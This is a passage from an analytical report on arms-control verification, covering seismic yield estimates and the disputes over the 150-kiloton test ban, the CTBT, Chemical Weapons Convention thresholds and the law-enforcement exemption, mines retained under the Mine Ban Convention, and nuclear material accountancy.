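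Seismologists could estimate the correction without visiting Kazakhstan, because some seismic waves travel along the surface and mostly avoid the hot rock. When they compared these waves with P waves from the same explosions, the two test sites differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

### The accusations against the Soviet Union

In April 1976 the US Air Force agency that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above the 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration later protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the agency's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the agency's estimates needed a correction for geology. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be reasonably sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, lawful tests near the limit were more likely to look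 like violations.

From 1981 until 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed these claims to a failure to allow properly for the two sites' geology. In calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a correction of 0.35 and combined P waves with surface waves where they could. They estimated that the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 149.7 kilotons, and that the largest was 161. A few estimates above the limit are expected, because about half of all measurements of a test at exactly 150 kilotons will be too high. The same method put about as many American tests as Soviet ones over the limit.

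The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviet Union had been testing right up to the limit before then, its later tests must have exceeded it. But the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. It also offered to let American scientists calibrate the Kazakh site, which would have exposed earlier violations as well as later ones.

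Some of these critics were not neutral. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study before he and Paine wrote about the dispute, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The weapons laboratories opposed a complete test ban, so Livermore had little reason to favour the Soviet side.

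### Where to set the alarm

Even with the right correction for geology, repeated measurements of the same yield would vary at random. A government therefore has to decide how far over 150 kilotons a measurement must be before it accuses another country of a violation. A smaller margin would catch more violations but would also lead to more accusations against countries that had kept to the limit.

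In the 1970s American officials put the accuracy of seismic estimates at a factor of 2. This means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The estimates are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If F is the factor of uncertainty, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ = ln F / 1.96. The chance that a test of true yield Y sets off an alarm at a measured yield of A is then:

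P = 1 − Φ(ln(A/Y) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

With a factor of 2, σ is about 0.35. An alarm set at 300 kilotons then falsely flags 2.5 per cent of 150-kiloton tests as violations, but catches only about 13 per cent of 200-kiloton tests. With a factor of 1.3, an alarm set at 195 kilotons has the same false-alarm rate and catches about 57 per cent of 200-kiloton tests. The table also includes a factor of 1.5, which most seismologists thought they could achieve without calibrating the Soviet site.

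| True yield | Factor of 2, alarm at 300 kt | Factor of 1.5, alarm at 225 kt | Factor of 1.3, alarm at 195 kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt (lawful) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 200 kt | 13% | 28% | 57% |
| 250 kt | 30% | 69% | 97% |
| 300 kt | 50% | 92% | over 99% |

Repeated violations are easier to catch. If the errors are independent, ten tests at 200 kilotons would have about a 74 per cent chance of setting off the least accurate of these alarms at least once. But 20 lawful tests at 150 kilotons would have about a 40 per cent chance of doing the same. A single high reading is therefore poor evidence of a violation, and the Office of Technology Assessment recommended judging the whole pattern of a country's tests. A limit on any quantity that inspectors can only estimate, including the FLOP in a training run, has the same problem.

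Officials and their critics disagreed about how much cheating a factor-of-2 uncertainty in measured yields would allow. In 1987 a Pentagon witness told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The critics replied that a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and that three such tests had one chance in 64,000 of all doing so.

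The critics were right about the statistics, but a cheater would have needed only a reading that a lawful test might also have produced, not a reading of 150. If the alarm were set at 300 kilotons, a 300-kiloton test would escape half the time, and three in a row would all escape one time in eight. Monitoring at this accuracy would probably expose a sustained series of large tests but could easily miss a single one.

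A cheater could not rely on random error, because a 300-kiloton test might be measured as 450 kilotons just as easily as less than 300. Systematic error is more useful to a cheater who knows about it, but only if it makes explosions look smaller, and estimates that did not correct for the geology of Kazakhstan made them look larger.

The Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor of 2 good enough, because one undetected test above the limit would bring little military advantage. Reagan officials disagreed, saying that most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so a secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons could matter. They also came to treat a factor of 1.3 as the acceptable standard. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many experts suspected officials chose this figure because it was the accuracy they claimed for a measuring system they wanted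 to install at Soviet test sites.

### One or two slight breaches

Seismologists can misjudge a test's yield, and weapon designers cannot predict it exactly either, so a country that aimed for exactly 150 kilotons could break the treaty by accident. In 1954 Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific, produced 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected.

Soviet officials raised this problem in the spring of 1974, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, and suggested an understanding about mistakes. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. These would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. Van der Vink and Paine report that people called this the "whoops" clause. According to a U.S. State Department record, Washington instructed its ambassador in Moscow to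 confirm the wording with the Soviet government, because American officials would have to describe it to the Senate. The United States also warned that it would review each breach in case it was part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

The understanding does not define how large a slight breach can be, and no one can tell from a seismogram whether a breach was intended. A government could deliberately conduct one or two tests a little over the limit each year and call them accidents. It would gain little unless yields just above 150 kilotons were especially useful. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore advised negotiators not to set a threshold just below a yield that matters for weapon design.

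The office compared the problem to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't stop a driver whose speed measures 58.7, because neither the radar nor the speedometer is that accurate. The equivalent measured yield, 160 kilotons, would not justify an accusation, whereas 180 to 190 would suggest a likely violation. The American and Soviet governments never agreed on such a figure. Their understanding excused explosions that accidentally exceeded the limit but did not mention errors in measuring yield, which caused most of the trouble.

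### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

Under the treaty's original protocol, each side would give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites. Seismologists could have used these yields to correct their formulas. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the US Senate delayed partly because Soviet yields were hard to measure. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988, and the figures would have been of limited use unless the other side could check them.

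The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so scientists could calculate the yield from the rate of shortening.

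The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, but an error of one metre in measuring the distance between the device and the crushed end of the cable would change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also required foreign scientists to make preparations beside the device before the explosion, so it could not detect a secret test. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers could match CORRTEX's accuracy once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site with a few explosions of known yield. Combining estimates from different seismic waves would also improve accuracy. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of 2, give a combined factor of about 1.5.

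In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismometers measured it at 140. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. The CORRTEX reading was well within a factor of 1.3 of a lawful yield, but the Reagan administration had spent years accusing the Soviet Union of violations on the basis of uncertain readings. Measurements of the two explosions also broadly confirmed the correction for geology that seismologists had estimated from a distance.

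In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. A station in Norway had recorded the wave that travels through the crust for four of them, and all four readings fell within a factor of 1.3. Four tests are a small sample. Van der Vink and Paine complain that the American government refused to release data on six more, even though the Soviet Union had agreed. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the Soviet violations "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

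The new protocol of 1990 let each side measure the other's tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, using either the cable method or seismometers at designated stations inside the other country. Each side could also inspect the sites of tests planned above 35 kilotons. The testing country declared the planned yield itself, but it could hardly disguise a test above 150 kilotons as one below 35, because foreign seismometers would still record the explosion.

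Under the protocol, if a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in a year, the other side could still measure two of its largest tests. After the first five years, this fell to one test a year. The protocol also prevented a country from splitting one large test into several small ones, by counting explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second of each other as one test and adding their yields.

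The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier, so American scientists never used their new rights on a Soviet test.

### Explosions for peaceful purposes

The 1974 treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, so a country could have tested a large weapon and called it engineering. The two governments closed this gap with the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which set the same limit of 150 kilotons for each peaceful explosion. Mislabeling a weapon test would then not have allowed a larger one. The treaty also required every explosion to have a genuine peaceful use, but inspectors did not have to determine whether it had one to enforce the limit. Under the 1990 protocol to the threshold treaty, any underground nuclear explosion at a weapon test site counted as a weapon test,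 whatever its stated purpose.

Group explosions needed a separate rule because an engineer might set off several devices at once to move a large amount of earth, and one oversized device could go undetected among them. The 1976 treaty allowed a group to exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side could identify each explosion and determine its yield, and it capped every group at 1,500 kilotons.

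The parties would exchange information about planned explosions and give each other access to the sites. The later protocol provided for the cable method, seismic monitoring and on-site inspection. Checking yields was harder than at a test site, because these explosions could take place in rock for which nobody had calibrated the seismic measurements. The Pentagon thought its yield estimates for Soviet peaceful explosions could be wrong by even more than a factor of 2. But both countries had stopped such explosions before they ratified the treaty in 1990, the United States in 1973 and the Soviet Union in 1988 amid environmental objections.

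### Low thresholds and yearly quotas

According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons had originally pressed for a quota that allowed roughly one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. These figures come from memory and are approximate. The negotiators had the 1974 treaty printed with a blank space for the threshold, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev were to fill in.

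A treaty could combine such a quota with a much lower threshold. Each country could test freely below a few kilotons and conduct a fixed number of larger tests each year to check that its weapons still worked. Other countries could count the larger tests by their seismic signals, and if the treaty required advance notice, any unannounced explosion above the threshold would be a violation. Inspectors would still have to measure yields near the threshold, as well as those of the larger tests if the quota limited their size.

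In the 1980s many American proposals focused on lowering the threshold. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) took up the idea after the Reagan administration had rejected a complete ban and the Soviet Union had stopped testing for 18 months to show its interest in one. The US House of Representatives voted in 1986 and 1987 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also stopped them and accepted monitoring, but neither vote changed American policy.

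The Office of Technology Assessment suggested lowering the limit in stages. It thought seismometers could already monitor a 10-kiloton limit well, even if the other side tried to hide its tests. The two countries could build a seismic network inside the Soviet Union that would work down to one or two kilotons, and lower the threshold once they had experience with it. Errors in estimating yield matter less at this size, since a factor of 2 around one kiloton covers only the range from half a kiloton to two. But small explosions are easier to hide, and monitors must distinguish them from many more earthquakes and industrial blasts.

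The United States later adopted a quota in its own law. In July 1992 President Bush limited American testing to six explosions a year, for safety and reliability only. Van der Vink and Paine say he was trying to prevent stricter legislation, but Congress passed it in September. The law stopped American tests until July 1993 and allowed no more than 15 in the following 42 months. Up to three could be joint tests with Britain and three could check reliability, while the rest had to improve safety. After 1996 all testing would end unless another country continued.

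This law combined a quota with a purpose exemption. Foreign seismometers could have counted 15 explosions, but they could not have shown whether a test was for safety or reliability. Congress could ask the weapons laboratories, whereas a treaty partner would have needed access to the weapon's design. The United States used none of the 15 tests. It had conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992 and kept extending its moratorium.

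### The move to zero

The end of the Cold War made a complete ban possible. The Arms Control Association (2025) gives much of the credit to a protest movement in Kazakhstan, which persuaded the Soviet government to close the test site there and, in October 1991, to suspend testing for a year. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in Geneva in 1994.

At first the nuclear powers wanted an exemption for very small explosions, but they could not agree on how small. American officials wanted a limit equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT, while French officials wanted a hundred tonnes or more. A high limit would have let experienced weapons laboratories continue useful nuclear experiments. A very low one would have had little value, and nobody could have checked compliance from abroad. Countries without nuclear weapons also objected to an exemption that only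 the nuclear powers could use. These countries had agreed in May 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to complete a test ban.

In August 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, found little need for very small tests to keep existing weapons reliable. That month France and the United States endorsed a ban with no exemption, and Britain and Russia soon did the same. The treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones.

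A zero limit removed the old argument about yield, because monitors who have confirmed a nuclear explosion no longer need to know whether it was 140 kilotons or 160. But the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States considers a *subcritical* experiment lawful because the nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction. A *supercritical* experiment produces a growing chain reaction and breaks the ban, even if it releases less energy than the chemical explosives around it. Distant seismometers cannot reliably distinguish the two when both are very small. The dispute therefore moved to events so small that monitors may fail to detect or identify them.

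### Accusations against Russia and China

The CTBT has never entered into force. According to the Associated Press's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), 44 named countries must ratify it first, and nine have not. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that the treaty had 179 ratifications by September 2026. The largest nuclear powers still said they observed a voluntary moratorium on testing.

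The United States has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019. In late 2025, President Trump accused both countries of testing and told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

In February 2026 American officials gave details of one alleged test. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 near China's Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест* reports that he considered it very likely to be a single explosion and unlike an earthquake or mining. Yeaw also said that China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and used a method that weakens the seismic signal.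 The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, examined satellite images of the tunnels at Lop Nur and found no conclusive evidence either way.

The signal was weak. The formula for wet rock in Nevada gives a magnitude of about 3.9 for one kiloton, more than one unit above the signal's magnitude. That formula is for a different kind of wave and a different site, so it cannot give a yield for the Chinese event. Yeaw could not give one either, because a muffled explosion might be much larger than its signal suggests. If China did muffle a test, the monitors would have recorded a weak signal, but a small conventional explosion could also produce one.

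China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the accusation "entirely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing, according to TAG24's *China responds to nuclear test allegations from the US*. Gazeta.ru's *В постпредстве ответили на обвинения России и Китая в ядерных испытаниях* (2026) reports that Russia's mission in Vienna said the test ban organisation's monitoring system had not confirmed the American claims. The mission added that the system's data cannot prove a violation before the treaty enters into force. Because the United States alleges tests designed to escape detection, the lack of confirmation does not show that there was no test.

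Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organisation, said in April that its network could detect even a relatively small nuclear weapon explosion anywhere in the world. He argued that any country developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it, and that everyone would know. He may be right about new nuclear powers, but the American claim could still be true because it concerns experienced powers and very small or muffled explosions. Yeaw argued that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if its rivals could conduct such tests while it kept to zero. He gave no public evidence that the rivals had gained a military advantage from such tests.

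Floyd also warned that a test by any country would lead others to follow. In August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the General Assembly that resuming tests could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Floyd wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify the CTBT together, but six other countries must also ratify before it enters into force. Until all nine do, no country can request an inspection under the treaty at Lop Nur or any other suspected test site.

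## Chemicals and landmines kept for permitted purposes

A factory can make the same compound for a plastic or for a weapon, and no instrument can measure which purpose it is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans toxic chemicals as weapons and exempts them for permitted purposes, rather than simply banning a list of substances. It also limits the most dangerous chemicals by weight. It sets no limit for one permitted purpose, law enforcement, and governments later disagreed about what this exemption allows. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 also sets no numerical limit on the landmines that its parties may keep for training.

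### A chemical judged by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Under Article II of the convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses, such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement.

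Under this rule, a city may use chlorine to disinfect its drinking water, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The rule also covers chemicals missing from the treaty's lists. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichoks were not on the lists then, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added them to the strictest list in 2019, and the OPCW (2020) issued guidance applying the existing declaration rules to them.

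A purpose rule is hard to verify because an inspector who finds a tank of some compound cannot see what the owner means to do with it. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on a similar rule and has no verification system. The chemical treaty, by contrast, sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, and sets thresholds for each, which gives inspectors something to measure.

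### From 100 grams to 200 tonnes

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. A party may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, so its police may not use them. It may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year. Without the yearly limit, a government could make a tonne, claim to have used it up in research and immediately make another.

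The treaty requires most production for these purposes to take place in a *single small-scale facility* that the government has approved. The treaty text, as India's National Authority CWC reproduces it, also limits the size of the facility's reaction vessels and bans equipment designed to run continuously. These rules therefore limit the facility's capacity as well as its output, so a government planning a breakout would need to build another plant.

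Three smaller allowances cover work outside this facility. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and other sites may each make up to the same amount for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes do not have to declare anything, and inspectors do not visit them routinely. Protective work, which is usually military, does not qualify for the laboratory exemption.

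A government could try to abuse the exemption by dividing production among many laboratories, but it would need more than 10,000 of them to produce a tonne in a year. The laboratory amounts also count towards the national limit, but the OPCW receives no declarations of these amounts, so it cannot fully check the total.

The other two schedules cover chemicals that companies use in larger amounts. Schedule 2 includes some toxic chemicals and many ingredients of chemical weapons, most of which have modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. India's National Authority CWC describes a fourth category of plants that produce organic chemicals on none of the lists. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the treaty's inspection rules, sets the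 thresholds for each category:

| Chemicals | A site must declare above | Routine inspections begin above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, at civilian laboratories | 100 grams | 100 grams |
| Schedule 1, at the single small-scale facility | Any amount | Any amount |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
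| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

All amounts are annual. For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold. A company that makes five tonnes of a Schedule 2 ingredient has to fill in a form every year, which takes little effort, but does not have to receive foreign inspectors.

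Inspectors also spend more time where the danger is greater. At the single small-scale facility, they check that the party has declared its production correctly and stayed within one tonne, and they may install monitoring instruments. At a Schedule 2 site, they may stay for up to four days after giving two days' notice. At a Schedule 3 site or one that makes unlisted chemicals, they may stay for one day after giving five days' notice, and the OPCW chooses these sites partly at random. A country receives at most 20 inspections a year for these last two categories combined. If it has 1,000 such sites, inspectors will visit each one at most once every 50 years on average.

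This arrangement concentrates effort on a few sites, but the amount of a chemical is an imperfect guide to risk. A small plant that can switch quickly between products might be more useful to a weapons programme than a huge plant that makes a single plastic. The treaty partly accounts for this at Schedule 1 sites other than the small-scale facility, where the number and length of inspections depend on the type of plant and its work as well as on the chemicals.

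The parties had to revise some of the figures. Schedule 1 includes saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for tests. The original rules required 30 days' notice before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical to another country, which delayed even shipments of a few milligrams. In 1999 the parties dropped the waiting period for saxitoxin transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, but they must still report these transfers.

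The one-tonne limit applies in addition to the purpose rule. A party with 800 kilograms of nerve agent must still be able to justify that amount for research or protection, but if it has 1.2 tonnes, inspectors can report a violation without knowing what the agent was for. The limit also reduces the harm if a government deceives inspectors about its purpose, because it gains at most a tonne from the exemption.

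If all 193 parties held a full tonne, the total would be 193 tonnes, compared with the about 72,000 tonnes that parties declared and destroyed under the treaty. A tonne could kill a great many people but would not sustain a military campaign, so by this measure the exemption leaves the treaty's main purpose intact.

The thresholds offer little protection against assassination, which requires only a tiny amount of a chemical agent. Inspectors could visit every declared site in a country and still miss a few grams made in a laboratory. According to The Trench's *OPCW*, Britain accused Russia at the 2021 OPCW conference of trying to avoid responsibility for poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent. Russia denies poisoning him. The *Condition 10(C) Report*, an American government assessment of compliance with the treaty, says Russia never substantively answered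 questions from 45 countries about the case.

### Law enforcement, the purpose without a number

The treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals not listed in its schedules whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Parties must declare which agents they hold for riot control, but need not declare the quantities. They may not use these agents as a method of warfare.

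The treaty does not define law enforcement. The word "including" suggests that the term covers more than riot control, but the treaty does not list the other uses or chemicals. Schelling's objection to a rule of "some gas" applies here, since each government can draw the line in a different place.

The dispute mainly concerned chemicals that act on the central nervous system and can make people confused or unconscious. In October 2002 Chechen militants took about 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped in an aerosol of a drug related to the painkiller fentanyl before they stormed the building, and it killed more than 120 hostages. A dose that puts one person to sleep can kill another, and nobody can control how much each person in a crowded theatre breathes.

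Some governments thought the police could use any chemical outside Schedule 1 if the type and quantity suited a police purpose. Others thought the exemption allowed only riot control agents. The broader reading would let a government develop incapacitating chemicals, buy equipment to spray them and train units to use them, while describing all of this as police work. Those units could later fight in a war. Inspectors would have to judge whether the police purpose was genuine, with no national limit on the amount and usually no declaration to start from.

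The schedules do little to help, because they cover one older incapacitating agent, BZ, and leave out most of the newer ones. The United States once produced BZ as a weapon, and its declaration threshold of one kilogram is the lowest in Schedule 2. If a newer drug with similar effects is on no schedule, a factory could make far more of it without declaring anything.

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort to narrow the exemption. The OPCW's Executive Council put off a decision in March 2020, according to slides by a British specialist (Dando, 2020). The Council adopted a text in March 2021, as the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) shows, and the full conference of parties followed on 1 December by a vote of 85 to 10. The OPCW (2021) announced that 52 countries had co-sponsored the text.

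The OPCW decision treats the aerosolised use of these chemicals as inconsistent with law enforcement. The *Condition 10(C) Report* says the decision was partly a response to concerns that Russia and Iran were developing such chemicals for offensive purposes. This is an accusation by a rival government, but the Moscow siege had already shown that Russia possessed one such chemical and could deliver it.

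Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the news agency TASS that the decision contradicted the convention and did not name the chemicals it restricted. He said that about 10,000 substances might fall under it, including many used in farming and medicine. The complaint about not naming chemicals is partly fair, since a list would make the boundary clearer. But the decision applies only when law enforcement sprays people, so hospitals may still use anaesthetics and farmers may still use pesticides.

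In 2020 Russia had proposed defining the main terms, including "law enforcement purposes" and "temporary disabling effect", and then amending the treaty. This would have settled more than a majority vote could, but any party, including Russia, could have blocked the amendment by voting against it. A conference decision needs only two-thirds of the votes cast. The 85 votes in favour were about 89 per cent of those cast, though they came from fewer than half of the parties.

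France's *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW* (2022) supported the decision on aerosolised central nervous system-acting chemicals but called for further discussion. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) said that the parties had now forbidden aerosolised use in law enforcement. *Treating People Like Roaches*, a post on the American legal blog Law in Action, points out that the ten parties that opposed the decision may not feel bound by it. They could argue that it interprets the treaty without changing its wording.

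The decision makes violations easier to prove after an incident like the one in Moscow. Investigators would need to establish only that someone had sprayed people with a chemical of this kind, whatever the reason. The decision is less useful before any chemical is used. If spraying is not a permitted purpose, a stock of chemicals meant for spraying is a stock of chemical weapons, but a government can claim that the chemicals are for hospitals. The decision also does not cover other methods, such as darts.

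### The minimum number of mines

The Mine Ban Convention entered into force in 1999. It prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near, and gives each party four years to destroy its stocks. Article 3 lets a party keep "the minimum number absolutely necessary" to develop and teach methods of detecting, clearing and destroying mines. Many parties have said this should mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands, but the treaty sets no figure.

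Each party must report once a year the number and types of mines it has kept. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate to count them or ask why a country needs that many. Deminers can practise with live mines or test new detectors on them, but the treaty contains no formula for calculating how many mines a training programme needs.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 62 parties that kept mines for training and research. Bangladesh and Finland each had more than 12,000, and another 21 countries had more than 1,000 each. These 23 countries alone therefore had at least 45,000 mines.

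The parties' own figures differ slightly. The Mine Ban Treaty States Parties' *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists 58 countries that report keeping mines. Bangladesh had 12,050 mines and reported using none in 2024. Belgium had 911 and reported using 23, a rate at which its stock would last about 40 years. It is hard to see how Bangladesh could need 12,050 mines for training if it used none in a year. Still, a low rate of use does not prove that a country's stock is too large, because it might need a reserve or several types of mine.

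Reporting has become patchy. Only 79 of the 163 parties required to report in 2025 (48 per cent) had done so by the time of the progress report. Belarus had not, so the latest figure for its stock, 4,489 mines, dates from 2023.

Public reports have nevertheless helped reduce some stocks. Turkmenistan originally announced that it would keep 69,200 mines for training. Campaigners objected that it could not need so many, and in 2004 it agreed to destroy them. More recently, Angola disposed of its last 511. Cambodia instead left the list by reporting that the mines it keeps do not meet the treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine.

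Even the largest of these stocks are small compared with the arsenals that the treaty eliminated. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. If all 162 current parties kept as many as Bangladesh, the total would be just under two million. That is far more than anyone needs for training, but most parties keep none.

The larger stocks belong to governments that missed the destruction deadline. Ukraine declared about 3.4 million mines for 2024 and Greece about 261,000. The deadline was a fixed number of years, so nobody disputes that Greece has been in violation since March 2008 and Ukraine since June 2010, but this clarity has not ended the violations.

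Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). All five are on or near Russia's borders, and they cited the security situation in their region, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Their explanation did not concern mines kept for training.

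Finland had one of the two largest training stocks, but this would have helped it little in a breakout. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028 and that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million. Finland's roughly 12,000 retained mines are little more than 1 per cent of its planned production. Finland regained the freedom to rearm by leaving the treaty, but rearming will require new production.

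### Fixed numbers and the standard of necessity

These cases are some evidence that fixed numbers and yearly reports restrain governments better than a standard of necessity. Governments have argued for two decades about the law-enforcement exemption, whereas everyone interprets the one-tonne limit the same way. Bangladesh can keep thousands of unused mines because no party can prove that it needs fewer. If Article 3 had set a limit of 5,000 mines, Bangladesh would have had to destroy more than 7,000.

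But countries can treat a fixed number as an entitlement. Under a limit of 5,000, a country with 900 mines could lawfully acquire another 4,100, and Angola would have faced less pressure to give up its last 511. The standard of necessity at least lets critics ask any country why it needs the mines it has. The one-tonne rule avoids this problem by combining that standard with a fixed number. Similarly, a government that wanted to train AI models for medical research above a ceiling could be required to state why it needs to and to stay within a limit on computation.

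The treaties differ in several other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a numerical limit. The OPCW can send inspectors to check a declaration, while the Mine Ban Convention depends on what governments choose to report. Chemical declarations are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close countries come to the one-tonne limit, or whether they would hold less without it. Mine reports are public, so excessive stocks are easier to notice, which may make Article 3 look worse by comparison.

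The two treaties also differ in membership. Russia, China and the United States belong to the chemical treaty but have never joined the mine ban. A limit is easier for governments to respect when they have little use for what it restricts. Most armies had lost interest in chemical weapons by the 1990s, while the countries near Russia have recently decided that they need mines.

Comparing the Schedule 1 and law-enforcement exemptions within the Chemical Weapons Convention removes some of these problems, because both have the same parties and inspectors. The Schedule 1 exemption, which has a numerical limit, has caused much less argument. But Schedule 1 chemicals are also subject to declarations and inspections, while police chemicals are mostly free of all these controls, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the numerical limit.

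The exemptions also differ in what they let a country do. Article 3 lets it keep mines and the Schedule 1 rules let it study nerve agents, but it may not lay the mines or use the agents on an enemy. The law-enforcement exemption, by contrast, permits the use of chemicals on people. A national limit in tonnes would not have protected the hostages in Moscow, since a small amount was enough to kill many of them. For this exemption, a ban on a method of use is more relevant than a limit on quantity.

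## Nuclear material exempted from inspection or limits

The IAEA can add up most of the nuclear material it exempts because a government has to ask for each exemption, whereas the OPCW cannot do this for what exempt laboratories make. The inspections that the NPT requires are part of a system called *safeguards*. The model for safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. It limits some exemptions by weight but lets a government withdraw any amount of material from safeguards to fuel a military submarine.

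### Material accountancy and the significant quantity

Safeguards rely mainly on *material accountancy*, which means checking that recorded stocks, receipts and removals add up to what is physically present. The operator of a nuclear plant records what arrives and what leaves, and from time to time measures everything on the site. The difference between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

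material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 48. Its books should show 102 kilograms. If the operator finds only 101.4, 0.6 kilograms are unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken it. Inspectors compare the government's reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements, and must state the margin of error along with the amount unaccounted for.

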